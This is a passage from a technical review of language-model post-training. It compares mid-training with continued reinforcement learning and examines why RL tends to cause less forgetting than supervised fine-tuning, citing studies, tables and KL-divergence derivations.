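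Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of GRPO on Lightning with and without mid-training to see whether the advantage from mid-training remained after RL. On SWE-bench Verified, the version without mid-training went from 61.2 to 60.4, and the mid-trained version went from 63.2 to 63.0. The mid-trained version kept its lead, but RL improved neither model. They point out that one seed and 20 steps aren't enough to tell whether mid-training increases how much RL can improve a model. They also found it hard to get clear gains from RL on Lightning after strong SFT, and RL on Super needed too much compute.

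Mid-training can also damage other abilities. Lightning used a learning rate chosen to favour agent skills. In a 100-billion-token test at that rate, its MATH-500 score before SFT fell from 79.7 to 61.7. A rate one-fifth as high kept the score at 78.8, but in early runs it had led to smaller gains after SFT.

Prediction loss was also a less useful guide than it had been for Cursor. Loss on held-out code and agent recordings improved with more mid-training, but it didn't track results after SFT closely enough for the team to choose between recipes. They used short SFT runs instead, which took more compute but measured those results more directly.

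### What each route costs

Developers report the amount of training in different units, so an exact comparison isn't possible. The Olmo figures below are the training times given earlier, converted to chip-hours. Digital Applied (2026) gives the token count for Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, and quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 went into its base model.

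| Route | Example | Training | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued RL | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | 1,550 more RL steps | 113,000 chip-hours |
| Mid-training, SFT and brief RL | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 100 billion tokens of mid-training, 100 billion of SFT, 82,000 RL responses | – |
| Continued pretraining and large-scale RL | Composer 2, 1.04 trillion | Code-heavy text, then RL on coding tasks | About three times the compute behind its base |
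| New pretraining | Olmo 3 base model, 32B | About 6 trillion tokens | 1.16 million chip-hours |
| New pretraining | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion tokens | – |

At the small end, *ExpRL* (2026) describes 500-step RL runs that each used a single machine with eight H100 chips.

In the Nemotron experiment, the model generated roughly 0.4 billion tokens during RL, about 1/250 of the 100 billion used for mid-training. Each RL token takes more compute, because the model has to generate it before learning from it, but this offsets only a small part of the difference. Mid-training can also be much longer, and Singhal and colleagues cite about 150 billion tokens for Kimi-Dev, another coding model, and 1.55 trillion for GLM-5.

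Continued RL doesn't always take much less time or compute than pretraining, though. For the 1B model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretraining and GRPO each took several days. If Robinson's figure is right, pretraining an equivalent of K2.5 would have added about a third to Cursor's own compute for Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which would make the addition less than a fifth. These shares don't separate continued pretraining from RL, and they leave out the work of learning how to pretrain a trillion-parameter model.

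The routes also need different data. RL needs tasks whose results can be scored reliably, and for Cursor that meant running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments. Mid-training needs a lot of suitable text, preferably mixed with some of the original pretraining data. NVIDIA had that data for its own models, but outsiders often don't. Anyone who goes back to a base model must also repeat the later stages. Singhal and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of SFT to turn each mid-trained model into a working agent. That data covered mainly agent tasks, so a general assistant would need more.

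## Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Starting from a released model saves work only if the new training leaves most of its other abilities intact. Three research groups found at about the same time that RL preserves these abilities better than SFT, but they gave different explanations. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

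### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, on three new tasks: maths, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT they used correct responses from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming).

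A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, kept those close to the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that each method achieved, and compared the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task. As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models' scores fell much more. In maths, even small gains came with large losses, while in chemistry and tool use most of the loss came at higher accuracy. SFT on 7B and 14B models showed the same trade-off in chemistry, so using a larger model didn't prevent the forgetting.

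### Distance from the starting checkpoint

The team needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits only. In the second stage, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

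They then tested which measure of change best predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL (starting network first) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL (trained network first) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
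| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The KL divergence was computed on images from the new task, so predicting the loss on clothing required no clothing images. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, including SFT runs with two different labelling schemes. For the language models, the fit with forward KL was weaker but still substantial (R² = 0.71). *GFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model moved furthest from its starting point and forgot most after SFT, and it moved and forgot little after GRPO.

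If forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from where it started, SFT should also forget little when its examples keep the model close. A toy experiment tested this with "oracle" labels for the digits, which were always correct but otherwise stayed as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. SFT on these labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did. So in the toy task, RL's advantage came from the answers it taught, and SFT on better-chosen answers could beat it. Nobody can compute such labels for a language model, because it has far too many possible responses.

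### On-policy data or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways that might keep a model close to its starting point. It trains on-policy, on responses the current model has just produced, and it also makes wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these using four training methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
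|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Both on-policy methods forgot little and stayed closer to the starting checkpoint at the same accuracy. SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, learns from wrong responses but behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong responses wasn't what reduced forgetting.

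The on-policy responses differ from the fixed ones in their source and in how recently they were generated. Separating the effects of these two differences would also require a fixed set of responses from the starting checkpoint.

### Why filtering keeps a model close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and the starting checkpoint gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. B and C are correct. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct answers, B makes up 0.3/0.45 of what remains, or 2/3, and C makes up 1/3. The KL divergence of this filtered distribution from the original is

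$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{0.3}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{0.15}=\log\frac{1}{0.45}\approx0.80$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If SFT instead teaches the model to copy a teacher that always answers C, the divergence is log(1/0.15), or about 1.90 nats. Both models are always right, but the second has moved more than twice as far.

Their lemma states that no always-correct distribution is closer than the filtered one. To see why, let p be the starting distribution, S the set of correct answers and q any distribution over S. Then

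$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. RL with a KL penalty approaches this distribution as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

The next step connects filtering to RL. With a 0/1 reward, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid S)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

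which is an SFT update on the model's own correct answers, scaled by its success rate. RL therefore keeps filtering the current model's answers and nudging the model towards what remains. The team's theorem says that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the start, among those the model can represent. One condition is that the possible policies form an exponential family, which those of a neural network generally don't. The team acknowledges that this may prevent exact convergence. In the toy task, RL did worse than the oracle labels, so it presumably didn't reach the best solution there either.

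The theorem also uses a different KL divergence from the empirical law. It concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. The two can disagree about which model is closer. Take two trained models that split their rare wrong answers between A and D in the original proportions:

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 0.1% of the time, gives B twice as often as C | 0.79 | 3.11 |
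| Wrong 1% of the time, gives C twice as often as B | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The first model is closer by reverse KL, which the theorem uses, while the second is closer by forward KL, which the law uses. So even if RL finds the solution with the smallest reverse KL, nobody has proved that this solution also has the smallest forward KL. The mismatch may not matter much, because the two measures predicted forgetting about equally well in the toy task. However, the team gives no reverse-KL figure for language models.

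The theorem also doesn't explain why a small change on chemistry questions should protect a model's programming ability. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL divergence and forgetting in its own theory. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies task sequences on which RL does forget, proves that KL divergence limits forgetting only when the divergence is measured on prompts from the old task.

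### Models with one mode or several

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on four post-trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one target task and measured the average loss in score on the others, including maths and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the target task and this loss, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss means the other scores improved on average. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and REINFORCE is RL without GRPO's comparison between responses.

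| Model and target task | SFT: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
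| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

RL usually gained less than SFT on IFEval, but it lost less elsewhere in every row.

Chen and colleagues were at first surprised that RL forgets less than SFT. SFT minimises forward KL and RL minimises reverse KL, both measured against an ideal target policy, whereas the forgetting law measures KL against the starting checkpoint. Forward KL penalises a model for missing anything the target produces, while reverse KL lets it settle on one part of the target, so one might expect RL to abandon old behaviour more readily.

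One possible explanation comes from a simulation with bell curves on a number line. The target has an "old" curve for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old position to reach the new one. When each method had matched 90% of the new curve, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and RL had lost 0.70, so SFT forgot slightly less. If the model has two curves, RL can move one towards the new task and leave the other almost unchanged. SFT takes probability from the old curve to cover the new data, and it lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to forget when the new curve was further away.

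Language models can do many different things, so the second case is probably the better analogy, though it is still only an analogy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a similar two-curve model and shows that the choice of target also matters. When SFT uses only new data, its ideal solution gives the old behaviour zero probability. RL with a KL penalty has a target that includes the old behaviour, which explains part of its advantage.

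Chen and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the four-method test. In "Self-SFT", the model imitates a fixed set of its own correct responses, sampled before training. Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, even though the lemma implies that it should be an ideal way to keep the model close to where it started. When trained this way on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated a 70B teacher.

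The Self-SFT model had moved far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 39.3, against 4.1 after GRPO. The lemma is about matching the whole filtered distribution, but Self-SFT trained twice on at most five responses per question. If B is the only correct answer in a small sample, imitation pushes the model towards B alone, which gives a KL divergence of 1.20 nats instead of 0.80. The responses don't need to be perfectly up to date, since sampling new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. The models trained this way still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task.

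### Reward variance and the KL penalty

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. The score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. But SFT did better on the last two tasks, including pathology images, where it scored 62.2 against GRPO's 41.3, so some of RL's stability may come from learning less. The SFT runs also used ten times the learning rate of the RL runs.

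Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the variance of the reward. They define the risk of an update by how much it changes the weights that matter for earlier tasks, and derive

$$\text{risk of an RL update}\approx\mathrm{Var}(r)\times\text{risk of an SFT update}.$$

If the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The maximum for any question is 0.25.

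This explanation has three problems. The derivation uses the reward minus its mean as the advantage, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance. Lai and colleagues say the effect makes updates gentler on questions where the model is uncertain, but in their formula those questions have the highest variance and so the largest updates. The formula also compares only single updates, and a run with smaller updates may need more of them.

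Their results also count against the idea that on-policy data is enough. ReMax, another on-policy method, ended with an average accuracy of 53.9, about the same as SFT's 54.0 and well below GRPO's 60.0. ReMax lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 12 points when the model reasoned before answering, but raised it by one point when the model answered directly, so the model may have kept the knowledge.

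All three groups tested RL without a KL penalty and agree that the penalty isn't the main reason for RL's advantage, but they disagree about whether it helps at all. Shenfeld and colleagues never used one in their language-model runs. Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Lai and colleagues kept almost the same average accuracy without it (59.5 against 60.0), but training became unstable on the last three tasks and they had to restart it several times. When their model reasoned before answering, its score on a test of whether an object is in a picture fell from 86.6 to 74.2 without the penalty but rose to 88.5 with it. The penalty may matter more over a long sequence of tasks than over one short run.

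### When distance doesn't predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on their two smaller models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve in *RL's Razor*. Consistent with the law, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, but the law was less reliable for comparing the two kinds of SFT. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a lower divergence than SFT on the teacher's responses (3.0 against 9.2) but lost more points on other tasks (14.0 against 11.9).

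*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, May 2026) reported a clearer mismatch. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and measured retention on TruthfulQA and MMLU. The "heavy" SFT run used settings chosen to cause forgetting. In on-policy distillation, the student model starts a response and a teacher model continues it, so the student learns how to continue from text it wrote itself.

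| Training | Drift | GSM8K (44.8 at the start) | Other scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.0096 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Heavy SFT | 0.0109 | 42.0 | 83% |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.0147 | 51.2 | 98% |
| Distillation from the heavy SFT model | 0.0109 | 46.6 | 95% |
| RL | 0.0110 | 47.2 | 99% |

Three of the models drifted almost equally far but retained between 83% and 99% of their other scores, and the one that drifted furthest retained 98%. Nie concludes that forgetting depends more on which partial responses the model trains on than on how far it drifts. But the drift measure compares the words in the models' responses, not their probabilities, so this isn't a direct test of the KL law. Mild SFT also improved maths more than RL did and caused no forgetting, even though it trained on fixed solutions.

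Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, did measure KL, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions. Their RL model retained more than their SFT model despite diverging further from the original model. They suggest that RL preserves more of the model's internal mechanisms. About 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the science questions were still in use after RL, against 52% after SFT. This isn't a direct test of the law either, because they measured KL on the retention benchmarks instead of the new task. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

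### Fewer changed weights, or smaller updates

RL might also forget less because it changes fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a more careful test and found that 36% to 92% stayed the same after RL, still far more than after SFT.

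Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many trainers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart, so adding 0.000003 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged after rounding. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, and the resulting models performed identically even though almost all their weights had changed. Sparse updates therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less.

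*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that trainers commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they are large enough to show in the 16-bit version. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that nearly all the 32-bit weights can change while about 99% of the 16-bit weights appear unchanged. The 16-bit weights appear unchanged mainly because RL's updates are small, and SFT can make similarly small updates with a lower learning rate.

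### How much depends on the learning rate

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 1B Llama model to match the token probabilities of an 8B teacher, using responses from either the student or the teacher and keeping everything else the same. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the responses mattered much less, and the best accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same, at 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's. Training on its own responses did help the student with harder versions of Countdown. The share of unchanged weights also depended mostly on the learning rate.

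This was distillation, so it doesn't show what would happen with a reward. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the original comparisons, including the case where Chen and colleagues had found that SFT forgot the most, which was Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings lowered SFT's score on the new task by about one point but prevented a loss of more than nine points on the old ones.

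Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT. The model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data. Smaller batches may explain the different result, because they give the model more updates in each pass. The language-model SFT runs in *RL's Razor* covered many settings, but none with a learning rate below 0.00001, so they may not have included the settings that change the model least.

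The choice of teacher also affects how much a model forgets during SFT. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own responses were presumably more like the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the RL models.

On-policy training may still be less sensitive to the choice of training settings. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with an on-policy method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked example. The on-policy method retained old abilities over a wider range of settings, but it too could forget badly when they chose settings only for the new task. Someone with good examples of the desired behaviour can therefore try SFT at several low learning rates before trying RL, as long as they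 measure both old and new abilities when choosing between runs.

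## When continued reinforcement learning does forget, and how to limit it

Most studies that found that RL causes little forgetting trained the model on only one new task. Lai and colleagues used seven tasks in a row, but their datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar questions in pretraining. A model probably keeps skills it picked up in pretraining more easily than ones it has only just learned.

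### Five recent tasks in a row

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* describes a harder test. The team trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on five datasets in sequence, covering medical questions, navigation, visual maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the model, before this training, scored low and gave the correct answers little probability. All five datasets came out between May and October 2025. Qwen3-VL's technical report dates from November 2025, so some overlap with the model's training data is still possible, but it's less likely than with the older datasets.

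The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. CPO, the team's own method, discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks seem to rely on.

| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
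| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

These averages include the last task, which no later training could disturb. Over the other four tasks, the average loss was 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with SFT. So RL still caused only about half as much forgetting as SFT, but the loss was large. On navigation, the GRPO model finished at 15.3%, below the untrained model's 20.8%. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters only reduced GRPO's average loss over all five tasks from 11.6 points to 9.5.

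The 4B model also lost abilities that the five tasks didn't cover. Its average on 11 other image benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after SFT. After GRPO, its score rose by 8 points on one maths benchmark but fell by more than 20 on a test of everyday scenes.

### What a KL penalty would have to measure

Adding GRPO's KL penalty raised the 4B model's final average by 3.7 points but lowered the 2B model's by 2.0. For both models, it lowered accuracy just after training on each task.

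The penalty measures change only on the new task's prompts. If an update during training on financial charts makes the model worse at navigation but doesn't change its chart answers, the penalty doesn't rise. It does discourage changes to the chart answers, which are the changes the trainer wants.

The team proves a limit on forgetting for a penalty measured in the right place. Let $\eta_{\text{old}}$ be a model's average reward on the old task, $\tilde\pi$ the model before the new training and $\pi$ the model after it. Then

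$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big|\ \le\ B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token, with the old model first, on old-task prompts and partial responses that the old model wrote.

The proof has three steps. The difference in reward can't exceed B times the total variation distance between the two models' responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between whole responses. That divergence is H times the average divergence per token.

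With a right-or-wrong reward, 500-token responses and an average divergence of 0.0001 per token, the limit is √(250 × 0.0001), or about 0.16, so accuracy on the old task can change by at most 16 percentage points. With 20,000-token responses and the same divergence, the limit is 1, so the bound allows any change in accuracy. The bound is only an upper limit, and a model can diverge a lot without getting worse.

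*RL's Razor* based its KL-forgetting law on KL measured on prompts from the new task. The bound suggests that such a law should be reliable only when the new and old tasks are similar enough that a change in the model's behavior on the new task indicates a change on the old ones.

### The order of subjects

Two studies from February 2026 found that the order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 problems from each of several subjects. Training on maths and then science gave scores of 83.3% in maths and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Models trained on only one of the subjects scored 82.8% in maths and 38.3% in science, so training on science first gave lower scores on both tests than training on a single subject.

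Some of the drop in the science score may come from badly formatted answers. The science test, GPQA, offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. In the training logs, the model began at around 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable answer. Later maths training could have made it less likely to choose an option, as well as weakening its knowledge of science. The model is also a base model, and a post-trained one should be less prone to this problem.

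When maths, science and logic puzzles were trained one after another, the best order averaged 70.0% and the worst 56.3%. Mixing all three subjects in one run averaged 71.9%. The difference was largest in logic, where the mixed run scored 95.4% and the worst order 63.8%. Logic came last in that order, so its low score came from the earlier subjects making it harder to learn, not from forgetting.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, call this effect rigidity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and open-ended chat in both orders. Chat training after maths ended 9.6 points below a run on chat alone, while maths training after chat ended only 1.3 points below a run on maths alone. They attribute the difference to entropy, which maths training usually lowers and chat training usually raises, and recommend starting with the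 subject that keeps entropy high.

Their results for Llama-3.1-8B don't support that advice. The model's average chat score was −0.1 when it trained on chat first and maths second, compared with 31.0 in the other order (scores on these benchmarks can be negative). Starting with chat may have left more room to learn maths, but the maths training then wiped out the chat gains. Choosing an order means weighing both effects, which can favour different orders.

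Mixing the subjects in every batch avoids the choice, but it didn't help much here. For Qwen, simple mixing scored 58.9 in maths and 38.0 in chat, no better than either order. One reason is that the two subjects often push the same weights in opposite directions. Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part. If the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a negative dot product, it replaces the first with

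$$g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

and treats the second in the same way. Take (2, 0) for maths and (−1, 1) for chat. Their dot product is −2, so the maths gradient becomes (1, 1), which is at right angles to the chat gradient and, for a small enough step, no longer harms chat. Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network. For Qwen, the chat score rose to 50.6 and the maths score to 60.0.

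### A longer sequence with supervised stages

Developers of agents often alternate SFT and RL, which makes forgetting harder to explain. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on maths, web search, online shopping support and instruction following, in that order. The maths and instruction-following stages used only RL, while the search and shopping stages began with SFT on successful examples because the base model couldn't call tools.

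| After training on | Maths (AIME 2026) | Search (NQ) | Shopping support | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shopping support | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The shopping stage undid nearly all the earlier progress in maths and search. We can't tell from these scores whether that stage's SFT or its RL caused the loss. The search score then more than doubled in the last stage, which used RL on instructions and included no search training. Much of the search skill must therefore have survived the shopping stage in a form the model had stopped using.

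The team also had each later checkpoint score text that the maths-trained model had written. Later checkpoints almost always favoured the same next token where that model had given it nearly all the probability. Most of the changes came at the few positions where the probability had been more spread out. A few changed tokens can still ruin a long solution, because the later steps depend on them.

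### NVIDIA's case for training in stages

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models are the main evidence that RL in stages can work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, it ran RL on human preferences, instruction following, maths, code and software engineering, in that order and with no KL penalty.

They give four reasons why this should cause little forgetting:

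- The model generates its own training data, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn reward.
- RL raises expected reward and doesn't force the model to match particular tokens.
- The rewards overlap, since a clear and accurate response does well in most subjects.
- They kept the prompts for different stages apart and moved from general skills to specialised ones.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because during maths RL the model samples responses only to maths problems and gets no reward for remaining good at chat. It keeps its old behaviour if the same weights and habits also help with maths, which is the third reason.

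The 8B model's scores show one large loss. The last column gives the finished model's scores, after RL on maths, code and software engineering.

| Test | After SFT | After preference RL | After instruction RL | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
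| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.7 |

Preference RL lowered the model's score on following precise instructions by 20.7 points. The team attributes the drop to training prompts that resembled the test's and to the reward model, which favoured answers that people like even when they broke a strict rule. The score recovered only because the next stage trained that skill directly. Three more stages of RL then barely changed it, which is better evidence for the team's view. The rewards in those stages also conflicted less with following instructions.

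The second version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a 30-billion-parameter model and more kinds of task. The team acknowledge that a well-designed sequence reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it as the number of tasks grows. They also moved instruction RL before preference RL, an order that had given much worse results in the first version. They could do this because preference RL now used a different reward model, which hardly affected instruction following, and it could repair the damage to chat. They conclude that no single order is best for every model.

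Another change was to combine three kinds of task (multiple-choice science, tool calls and structured output) in one stage, after the team found that they didn't interfere with one another. The team also used a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.03) during preference RL to protect other abilities.

The largest addition was a stage of on-policy distillation partway through the sequence. The student model writes a response, and an earlier checkpoint that is good at that subject acts as the teacher. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own advantage,

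$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the prompt and the response so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39.

The maths teacher was the SFT checkpoint, taken before any RL. The team chose it because it was already strong at maths, and because some RL stages had shortened the model's reasoning and hurt its maths. In a maths-only run, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

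On difficult chat prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while preference RL reached 80.7 after 160 steps. These step counts exclude the preference RL used to train the chat teacher. Distillation takes much less compute when the teachers already exist, as they do when a team has saved its earlier checkpoints.

### Forgetting within a single run

A model can also forget while it trains on one fixed set of problems. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the model's influence on which problems and responses it learns from. Once the model solves a problem in every attempt, that problem stops contributing to GRPO's updates, while other problems continue to change the weights. The model also stops producing some of its earlier solutions, so it no longer learns from them.

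An average score can hide these losses. Shen and colleagues therefore record each question's success rate m at every saved checkpoint, and its best rate so far, m*. They then split the net change in the average into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar m(t)-\bar m(0)}_{\text{net gain}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(t)-m(0)]}_{\text{attained gain}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(t)-m(t)]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}.$$

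Suppose the success rate on one question goes from 20% to 80% and back to 50%, while another goes from 40% to 30% and then to 60%. The average rises from 30% to 55%. The attained gain is the mean of 60 and 20 points, or 40, and the unrecovered loss is the mean of 30 and 0, or 15. The net gain is the difference, 25 points, and so leaves out the 15 points that the model learned and then lost. Measurement error tends to make m* too high, which inflates the attained gain and the unrecovered loss equally and leaves the net gain unaffected.

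To test whether the changing data alone causes forgetting, the team saved every response with a positive advantage from a GRPO run. They used SFT to train two fresh copies of the starting checkpoint on these responses, one in the original order and one in random order. Each copy was trained on every response once, with the same settings.

| Model, task and order | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
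|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths, original | 15.6 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths, shuffled | 14.0 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, code, original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, code, shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0 | 77.6 |

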